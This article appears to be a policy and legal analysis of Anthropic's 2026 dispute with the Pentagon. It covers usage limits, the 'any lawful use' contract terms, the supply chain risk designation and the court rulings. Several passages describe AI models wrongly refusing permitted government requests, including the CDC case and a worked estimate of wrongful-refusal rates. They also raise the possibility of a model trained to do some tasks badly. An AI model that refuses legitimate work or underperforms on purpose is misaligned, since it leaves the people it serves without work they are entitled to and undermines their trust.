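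The agreement was larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the two sides signed it. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so the agreement's ceiling then equaled about 14 percent of a quarter's revenue. Within a year, quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold. The government had become a minor customer of the chip industry in much the same way, but over more than a decade.

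### How small a customer

Governments provided less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Financial Express, citing the amended prospectus the company filed in November 2026 for its public share sale. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, which covers an earlier draft, puts the share at less than 1 percent of annual revenue. The two figures may cover different periods. Neither separates the US federal government from other governments, so the federal share could be lower.

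No single customer provided more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the top five together provided about 25 percent. Revenue for those months was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, so the top five spent an average of about $1.7 billion each. That is more than eight times what the Pentagon could spend over two years under its agreement. The Pentagon could still be a large account compared with most customers, since only about 250 spent $10 million or more over twelve months.

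Defense contractors depend much more on the government. Lockheed Martin made 73 percent of its $71 billion in sales to the US government in 2024, according to its annual report. Palantir, whose software the military uses to analyze intelligence, earned about 42 percent of its $2.9 billion in revenue from the US government that year. The share hardly changed in 2025, although Palantir's revenue grew by more than half. Google is at the other extreme. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, which works out to $200 million in less than five hours.

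Revenue probably overstates what Anthropic would lose by giving up the Pentagon's business. Nolan reports that the company's adjusted operating margin was 15 percent in the third quarter. If the Pentagon spent $100 million a year and was as profitable as the average customer, it would contribute about $15 million in profit. Anthropic was also paying high prices for extra computing capacity on short-term deals, and it could buy less if losing a customer freed some of its capacity. That saving might be small, because models for classified work run on separate computers.

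Civilian agencies pay AI firms almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged for each agency to get a year of OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1. Anthropic also charged $1, Google 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. The firms presumably hoped that officials would come to rely on the products and later pay full price.

These deals are a bargain for taxpayers, but a government that pays only $1 gains little leverage by withholding payment. It can only threaten not to buy from the firm in the future. If an agency reorganizes its work around one model, it may also find it hard to switch, and the seller can then raise the price.

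### Who signs the contract

An AI firm can sell to the government directly or through another company. The choice affects which rules apply and whether the firm can do anything about a use it has forbidden.

The standard clauses in an ordinary federal contract let the government end the contract whenever it chooses or order changes to the work. They also typically require the firm to keep working during a dispute and claim money afterward, Tillipman explains. An "other transaction" agreement, like the one Anthropic signed in 2025, has no such defaults. The parties have only the rights they negotiated, including any right to stop work during a dispute.

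An agency can also get a model through a cloud provider or a reseller. The agency then signs a contract with that company, which passes on the AI firm's usage policy, perhaps with changes. If a cloud provider hosts the model, as it may, the AI firm might need the provider's help to see what the agency is doing or to cut off access.

When the government uses an AI model through a prime contractor's product, the AI firm is even further from the user. The military uses Anthropic's model, Claude, inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Washington Post reported that Claude was proposing targets there for the 2026 campaign in Iran. The limits on such use may be in Anthropic's commercial agreement with Palantir, to which the Pentagon is not a party.

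| Route | Who signs with the government | Source of the AI firm's limits | What the AI firm can do about a forbidden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal contract | The AI firm | The contract, alongside standard federal clauses | Usually keep working and make a claim later |
| "Other transaction" | The AI firm | Whatever the two sides negotiated | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Cloud provider or reseller | The provider or reseller | Terms the provider or reseller passes on | Act through the provider, or cut off access if it controls it |
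| Prime contractor's product | The prime contractor | The AI firm's agreement with the prime contractor | Enforce that agreement against the prime contractor |

Anthropic used at least two of these routes at once, so new terms in its own agreement with the Pentagon would not necessarily have changed the terms for Claude inside Maven.

### "Any lawful use"

In a January 2026 strategy memo on AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term within 180 days. The term lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the seller's usage policy prohibits. Hegseth also told the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman quotes his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behavior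 matches what people intend).

Anthropic had supplied the military since June 2024 and was the first frontier AI firm to put its models on the government's classified networks. According to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the firm was willing to support all lawful national security uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human taking part in the decision.

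Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans because it considered this a violation of fundamental rights. It objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's models are too unreliable and would endanger American troops and civilians. The second objection could disappear as models improve, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

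Pentagon officials said they had no interest in either use. They objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do with a tool they had lawfully bought. Congress and the courts already set limits on the military, and officials answer to them, while voters have no say in a company's usage policy. If several suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to track which model they could use for which task.

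The Pentagon also had a practical worry that a supplier able to enforce its own limits might switch off a model in the middle of an operation because it misunderstood what the military was doing. Anthropic replied that, as far as it knew, its exceptions had not affected any government mission. That reply covers only past missions, and a commander planning for a war may reasonably care more about what the supplier could do in a future one.

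The two sides also disagreed about how much protection the law already gave. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. An AI model could combine these records into detailed profiles of millions of people, and much of this might be legal. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can change it without Congress's approval. An "any lawful use" term could therefore permit uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out, even if current officials did not plan them.

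Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until the evening of February 27 to agree. By then officials were threatening to exclude Anthropic from the defense supply chain or to use the Defense Production Act against it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told CBS News that the department had offered to acknowledge the existing surveillance laws and weapons policies in writing. Anthropic thought the new wording would let the government set the limits aside when it wanted. Amodei refused on February 26, and the next day Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

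The Pentagon's purchases were too small to make Anthropic give in. The company also held out when officials threatened other parts of its business, as we would expect of a firm acting on principle. But it also had commercial reasons to do so, because its position was popular with many users, and hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting it.

Anthropic's managers may also have more freedom than most to give up profitable work. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust can generally choose a majority of the directors, and the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters after the company goes public. Outside investors who wanted the Pentagon's business back would therefore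 struggle to force a change of policy.

### What rival firms accepted

The Pentagon had other suppliers. Days before the deadline, xAI had agreed to let the military use its models on classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Hegseth's announcement on February 27. The company had negotiated it in a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it was "rushed."

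OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" but tied sensitive uses to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance, intelligence and autonomous weapons. The company says the contract refers to these rules as they stood at signing, so later policy changes should not loosen the limits. Tillipman sees the main difference from Anthropic's position as who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI left the interpretation largely to the government.

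After a public backlash, Altman announced amendments on March 2. The new text rules out intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws." OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using its services.

The word "intentionally" could leave a large gap in the contract. Suppose an analyst asks a model to find a foreign agent's contacts in a database of phone locations, and the model also lists Americans who visited the same building. The Pentagon could argue that it did not intend to monitor the Americans. Whether producing that list would breach the contract depends partly on how the contract defines surveillance, and OpenAI has not published the full text.

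OpenAI kept some technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, where the company can update the software that checks for forbidden uses, and its own staff with security clearances are involved. If this works as OpenAI describes, it could block a forbidden request before the model carries it out, while a lawsuit could only come afterward. But Hegseth's memo seems to treat such safeguards as obstacles when they block lawful uses. Altman told his staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them."

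Google accepted similar terms for classified work, The Information reported in April 2026. Its agreement reportedly allows the government to use its models for any lawful government purpose. It also describes the models as not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful military decisions and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. The agreements with seven companies that followed in May cover "lawful operational use."

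Competition among suppliers gave the Pentagon leverage that its small purchases did not. In February its threat to drop Anthropic was hard to carry out. According to the Washington Post, commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. According to Fortune (2026), by June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer rely on one provider.

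Altman described the same pressure from the seller's side when he told employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

It is unclear how much of this was ordinary competition. Google and the companies that signed in May had seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused. They may have wanted the contracts, feared the same treatment or agreed with the Pentagon about who should decide. OpenAI and Google still obtained some wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" left some room for negotiation.

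### A contract as a limit on the government

In the missile plants, contracts let officials supervise a firm, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to use contracts to limit what officials did. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that contracts are badly suited to this. They bind only the companies and agencies that sign them, and the public has no part in writing them. A ban on surveillance in one firm's contract doesn't stop an agency from using another firm's model for surveillance.

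Contracts are also easier to change than laws. OpenAI rewrote an important term on domestic surveillance within days because its employees and users were angry. That change tightened the limit, but a later negotiation could loosen it just as quickly, perhaps without anybody outside noticing.

Limits on use are also hard to enforce. The government decides in the moment whether a use is lawful, and a firm that disagrees may have to wait months or years for a ruling. The firm could end the contract, if it has that right, but by then the military has already done what the firm objected to. If the military depends on the model, as it did on Claude, officials may not let the firm leave.

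Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should answer these questions. Her argument partly supports both sides. The Pentagon can agree that a company's usage policy is a poor substitute for law, and Anthropic can agree that the government should not be the only judge of its own conduct. But new laws would not remove every difficulty she describes, because military agencies interpret laws, often in secret, and a court may not learn of a violation for years. A firm that can block a forbidden request could still provide some protection in the meantime.

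GSA has proposed applying the Pentagon's approach in civilian agencies. Its March 2026 draft clause would let those agencies use AI systems for any lawful government purpose and forbid a system from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of the seller's policies. GSA took comments until early April and left the clause out of that spring's update to its main purchasing contracts.

The clause would cover far more ordinary work than Hegseth's memo, such as summarizing benefit claims or answering letters. Few firms would object to those uses, but some might object to the rule on refusals, because a model can refuse a request by mistake or refuse it because an answer would help someone build a weapon. A firm would need to know whether such a refusal counted as a discretionary policy or as part of how the product works.

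### Use, training, security and pace

The contracts have largely given the government supply on its own terms. It can choose among several firms, most of which have accepted its position on lawful use. The contracts do much less for its other aims because they mainly concern models the firms have already built.

Officials can learn a good deal by testing a finished model and using it every day, but this does not let them see the next model early, as the Air Force could with SAGE. Some of the monitoring in OpenAI's agreement is done by the company, which checks how the military uses its product.

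A few contract terms do affect training. When Anthropic announced its 2025 agreement, it described prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further for a particular task, so officials could influence the version they would use, but not the original model. A ban on refusals could have a similar effect, because models learn during training which requests to decline. To comply, a firm might have to train a separate government version, leaving the commercial one unchanged.

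A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, matter most for security because someone who stole them could run the model without the firm's permission. The rules for classified networks and facility clearances protect the copies of the weights used for classified work. The same model may also run in commercial data centers. The published terms of the military agreements do not require the firms to protect those copies to the same standard, so a thief would presumably target them instead.

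The contracts have the least effect on the pace of development. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. That implies a total of nearly $19 billion, so the Pentagon's full $200 million would have covered about three days of that spending. The company has also committed to roughly $895 billion in future spending, nearly all for computing, and needs rapid sales growth to pay for it.

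The Pentagon would have to outbid Anthropic's other customers to steer the company's engineers as the Navy steered those on Poseidon. Anthropic's top five customers average about 5 percent of its revenue each, and even a customer of that size would have trouble persuading it to delay a model that the rest were waiting to buy.

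## Excluding a firm from the defense supply chain

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, officials tried to stop other companies from using Anthropic's products, which threatened sales many times larger than its sales to the Pentagon. They could have let the contract lapse and bought from other AI firms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help them switch.

### Three ways to cut off a supplier

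The mildest step is to stop buying. An agency can end a contract under its terms or let it run out, which requires no extraordinary powers, according to an article in Lawfare. The supplier loses what the government was paying, which for Anthropic was at most $200 million over two years.

The government can also bar a firm from competing for later contracts. It usually does this through debarment, which agencies use against contractors that have committed fraud, for example. The firm normally gets notice and a chance to respond. A debarred firm also loses some sales to other companies, because contractors generally may not give it a subcontract worth more than $45,000 unless they are buying an off-the-shelf commercial product. Most of the lost sales are still those to the government itself, and all governments together provided less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

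A third step is to tell contractors not to use the firm's products. In the model of what refusing costs a firm, this step raised Firm B's cost from 1 to 9. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's executives estimated that the measures of February and March 2026 could reduce its revenue for the year by "multiple billions of dollars." Even $2 billion would be 20 times the average of $100 million a year that the Pentagon could spend under its agreement with Anthropic.

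The damage depends on how much of a contractor's business the order covers. Suppose an aerospace company uses Claude to write software for a missile, design parts for an airliner and check its payroll. An order limited to Pentagon work would end only the missile work, while an order against all dealings with Anthropic would end all three uses.

### A social media post and two laws

On February 27, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies such as the Pentagon would get six months to phase it out, and he threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have forced a cloud company that served the Pentagon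 to stop hosting Claude for hospitals and banks.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic. The agency that oversees nuclear weapons sent the company stop-work orders.

On March 3, Hegseth made formal supply chain risk designations under two laws. Such a designation lets the government exclude a supplier from federal contracts and from contractors' work on those contracts.

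Congress passed one of the laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, after a foreign intelligence service got into the Pentagon's classified networks through malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. The law lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons, but only if there is a danger that "an adversary" could sabotage or "otherwise subvert" the system. The exclusion can cover equipment that the contract requires a contractor to use, but not equipment that the contractor happens to buy while doing the work.

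The other law is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its wording is similar, but it covers risks from "any person" and adds the risk that someone could "otherwise manipulate" a product. An order under this law applies contract by contract, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses. Once a contracting officer has applied the order to a contract, the contractor cannot use or supply the excluded product in performing that contract. The order does not necessarily affect the contractor's commercial work or back office.

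| Measure | Required danger | What a contractor has to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's February 27 post | None, because no law authorized it | All business with Anthropic |
| Section 3252 | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Supplying Anthropic's products for those systems |
| Section 4713 | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product | Using Anthropic's products on the Pentagon contracts the order covers |

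Under both laws, the secretary must find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 also normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before the secretary decides. Hegseth skipped this step, citing an "urgent national security interest," according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

An order limited to Pentagon contracts can still cost the supplier other sales. A contractor has to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it uses the product on covered work, and Mondaq advises contractors to keep evidence that they have separated the product from that work. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on Claude, a tenth of it for Pentagon work. Proving the separation would cost $400,000 a year, while using a slightly worse model for everything else would cost $300,000. The company would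 drop Claude entirely, and Anthropic would lose $2 million a year, although the order covered only $200,000 of that spending.

### What the California court decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Its other claims went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. On March 26 she suspended the two social media orders and the section 3252 designation, and on August 27 she ruled against the government on most of the claims.

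Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Constitution protects speech about matters of public concern, and she held that the limits on military AI were one, even though they came up in a contract negotiation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation. He listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for seeing a greater risk. The memo is unusually direct evidence of a motive that officials would normally have reason to hide.

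The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. It pointed out that Amodei had spoken publicly about AI safety for years, but officials acted only after the company rejected their terms. Lin answered that the same two restrictions had been in place for two years. During that time the Pentagon had praised Claude and, after 18 months of checks, given the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

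Lin also argued that accepting the terms would not have prevented Anthropic's designation, because government lawyers later said they feared the company could secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. This argument is less convincing because Hegseth had threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused, so agreeing would presumably have prevented that.

Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert attacks on military systems, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on restrictions in its contract. She also found that officials had not followed the required procedure. Nothing in the record showed that they had considered less intrusive measures, and the Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, not from the official negotiating the contract.

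The government's other conduct made the stated fear hard to believe. Before the designation, Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that officials were making a public example of the company and might have quietly signed a deal afterward.

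She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by excluding it without first telling it why. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The company could have explained this within days if asked.

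Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from unrelated dealings with Anthropic, but they refused to agree to a court order against the ban. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have enforced the ban quietly by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it. A court would have difficulty detecting this, so the post may still have frightened some contractors.

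The ruling did not require anyone to buy from Anthropic. The Pentagon could still choose other AI firms and end its contracts by lawful means.

### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The section 4713 exclusion remained in force throughout. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

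On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk under section 4713 without malicious intent. In their view, Anthropic already "manipulates" how its product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

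Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" should be read as hostile because it appears beside words such as "sabotage." The majority replied that the word does not always imply a bad motive and that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions."

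By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after the Pentagon installed it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could supply changed versions later. It also cited government tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

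The majority rejected the other objections. It accepted that no less restrictive measure would have met the Pentagon's concern. It found that officials had failed to give Anthropic the required notice, but considered the error harmless. On free speech, it concluded that the company had been excluded for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, one of the three judges who refused in April to suspend the exclusion, dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, her dissent rested on the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Clearinghouse writes that she argued Anthropic did fall within that definition, but it probably meant "did not," because the argument as written would have supported the majority.

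The two courts could reach different results on the statutes because Congress wrote "adversary" in one and "any person" in the other. Their views of the motive are harder to reconcile. Lin thought officials were punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought they were reacting to a refused contract term. The courts may have differed partly because Lin was also judging the two social media posts, which were full of insults and went far beyond the Pentagon's contracts, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower order.

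The D.C. Circuit's reading could affect many other suppliers, because AI firms routinely train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making weapons. If training a refusal counts as manipulation, any of these firms could be a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its aims. Officials would still have to show that a particular refusal created a significant risk, but after this decision a court may not examine that claim very closely.

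On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

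On November 18, the government opposed the request for rehearing, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek 2026). The full court does not appear to have ruled by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

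### Whether a supplier's limits endanger operations

Michael first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of a battle, but this argument did not hold up in the lawsuits. Anthropic cannot access the systems that run Claude Gov, the version for government use, or see the military's requests, and an installed model does not change by itself.

The government has a better argument about future versions of the model. Anthropic decides how to train them and openly says that some military uses are wrong or unsafe. It could train a model to refuse those tasks or do them badly, and the Pentagon might not find out until a commander needed the model's help. A mistake in training could have the same effect.

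Testing reduces the danger but cannot remove it. Suppose the Pentagon tries 10,000 requests on a new model that wrongly refuses one request in 100,000. There is about a 90 percent chance that it will find no wrongful refusals. If the armed forces then send a million requests a month, they will get about ten wrongful refusals each month. Most of these may do no harm, but one could come while an officer is deciding whether an approaching aircraft is hostile.

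Anthropic replies that the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new version under realistic conditions, and that the Pentagon decides whether to install it. If officials do not trust the next model, they can keep the old one or buy another firm's. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot fully inspect. A model from OpenAI or Google could contain the same hidden fault.

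The remaining difference between Anthropic and its rivals is trust. The government's lawyers pointed to two incidents. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Later an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState identifies the operation from the court record as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and nobody has shown that it tried to interfere.

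Michael also said that Anthropic had wanted the military to call for permission, in real time, before making an exception to one of the company's limits. Anthropic had apparently offered this to make the limits more flexible, but a commander under attack could reasonably regard it as a danger.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that Lin underestimated the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy from Anthropic.

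There is also some reason to keep Claude out of contractors' work on weapons. A contractor may use the commercial version, which has stricter terms than Claude Gov and safeguards that can sometimes block a request while it is running. The Pentagon may not know which version a subcontractor uses or when it changes. Michael stressed this problem in a November 20 interview with CNBC, saying that Anthropic's terms forbid "weapons development," which is much of what defense contractors do. RedState reports that Anthropic has allowed the government to use Claude for weapons development, so Michael may have been thinking of the commercial terms.

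None of this justifies stopping an aerospace company from using Claude for its payroll or its airliners, because a fault there would not affect a military operation. The broad ban makes sense only as a way to raise the cost of refusing.

### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

Anthropic's executives described the early damage in sworn statements, claiming that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with fear or doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year had replaced Claude with a rival's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. If all the measures took effect, the executives expected the company to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon.

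The company had an interest in making its losses look large, since it was asking the courts to stop them. But trade associations for government contractors also told the California court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. The government did not dispute that defense contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude and that many were looking for a way to stop using it.

Anthropic kept growing despite the losses. Its quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, and its shares began trading on November 19, valuing the company at nearly $2 trillion. The company had sold the shares at $83, and they closed that day at $97.17, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The price had already fallen below $90 when Michael gave his CNBC interview the next day, so the fall is weak evidence of what investors thought of the exclusion.

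Anthropic's growth does not prove that the threat was empty either. Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month, so she gave little weight to revenue figures from after that date. The narrower section 4713 exclusion remained in effect, and Anthropic prospered despite it. A total ban on business with defense contractors might have done much more harm, particularly if the large cloud providers had complied.

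Anthropic does not seem to have changed its position on the two disputed uses, so the exclusion gave the Pentagon no leverage over them. The company had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions in negotiations before the designation. Afterward the two sides exchanged more draft wording but did not reach an agreement, and in November Michael was still complaining about the company's terms.

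Anthropic held out in March, when it faced the broadest ban and no court had yet helped it. That fits a firm acting on principle, but its lawyers may have told it that the ban was unlikely to survive. If so, a firm interested only in profit might have done the same.

Other firms may have responded differently. Contractors' associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and a group of 38 people working in AI said the measures discouraged open debate about the technology's risks. If the Pentagon wanted to warn other suppliers, it could have succeeded without changing Anthropic's mind. The evidence that other firms were deterred is thin, because a firm that decides not to object leaves little record of that decision.

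### What the exclusion cost the Pentagon

The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. Counting from the March 5 order, that period would have ended at the start of September, but Mondaq gives September 30 as the deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities.

The military kept using Claude for operations in the Iran war even after the talks had failed, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC. Hegseth's original post had required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. In court, the company pointed out the contradiction of calling its product a danger while demanding more of it. A phaseout sensibly avoids sudden disruption, but it is hard to reconcile with a risk so urgent that there was no time to hear the supplier's side.

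In June the Pentagon claimed it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, but it did not say how well the replacements performed or how much the change cost. Staff had to test new models, rebuild software around them and learn to use them. Three months after the designation, up to a third of the work still depended on Anthropic. In November Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain work, which suggests that some other use continued.

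Contractors also had to search their products for Claude and redesign some of them. Where a contract reimburses costs, the Pentagon may pay for part of this work.

The government's interest in Anthropic's newest technology made a complete break difficult. In April the company announced Mythos, a model especially good at finding weaknesses in software. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. In May, Michael called Mythos a "separate national security moment" and said the whole government was dealing with it. Defense contractors generally have no such exception. A contractor working under the exclusion order needs a waiver to use Claude, even if it is the best tool for finding a flaw in a missile's software.

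## Legal powers that do not depend on buying

Excluding Anthropic from the defense supply chain still relied on the government's role as a buyer. Other legal powers apply even to a technology firm that has never sold the government anything. Officials can use some of these powers to compel a firm to supply a product or hand over information, and others to forbid it to sell a product it already has.

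### Putting the government's orders first

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president give government orders priority and require information from industry. If officials give an order a priority rating, the seller must fill it before its other orders, even if other customers signed earlier or pay more. Suppose a company has promised builders all 100 generators it makes each month. If the Army places a rated order for 20, the Army gets the first 20 and some builders have to wait. The act protects the company if the builders sue over the delay.

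The Army has to pay for its generators, so a priority order is still a purchase. But the order's force comes from the law, and it works just as well for a customer that buys 1 percent of the company's output as for one that buys half.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that a priority order would give the government the same Claude product as other customers, but ahead of them. That could help when computing capacity is short, but in February the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms.

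Under the act's broader powers, the president can require a capable firm to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein draws on the work of James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the power since.

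Officials also use the Defense Production Act without compelling anybody. In June 2026 President Trump invoked a section that lets the government and private firms make "voluntary agreements," so that munitions makers could work on shortages together, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Officials chose to ask these firms for advice and cooperation even though the government is their main customer. In October Trump used the act to offer financial incentives for oil production and refining.

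### Reports on models still in training

The DPA's power to collect information is separate from its power over orders. Officials can demand reports and records from a firm whether or not the government is buying anything from it.

In October 2023, President Biden used this power in an executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the Commerce Department set a different threshold, the order mainly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that probably no model had reached at the time.

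These reports could have given officials an early view of a model they had not paid to develop. That view would have been narrower than the Air Force's of SAGE, because the firms wrote the reports and officials had no part in designing the model.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Rozenshtein notes that Republicans had criticized the reporting rules as overreach. The information power remained in the act, so a later president could use it again without asking Congress for a new law, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

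### The threat to compel Anthropic

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms. He seems to have meant the power to compel supply, which is much more coercive than Biden's reporting rules. Whether the act would have given him the authority depends on what he wanted Anthropic to do.

He could have demanded the same model without the contract's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government would argue that this was an existing product on new terms, since the weights would not change. Anthropic would answer that its limits were part of the service and that it did not offer Claude to anyone without them.

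The regulations partly support each side. A firm can normally reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the firm's "regularly established terms of sale," but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The allocation power also lets the president set conditions. Rozenshtein thinks that power's broad wording gives the government a slight advantage, though he quotes another legal analyst, Charlie Bullock, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk."

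Even under new terms, Claude would have refused the tasks it was trained to refuse, so the Pentagon might also have needed to make Anthropic retrain it.

The government would have a harder time defending an order to retrain. Some agencies have said the government can use the act to force firms to make products they do not ordinarily supply, but Baker argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant that. The regulations normally let a firm reject an order for something it does not make. The government could reply that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

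Courts have also become warier of finding large powers in vague laws. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs, and three justices in the majority saw no exception for emergency or national security laws, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026). In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The government would be in a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows it to compel production, unlike the law it used against Apple.

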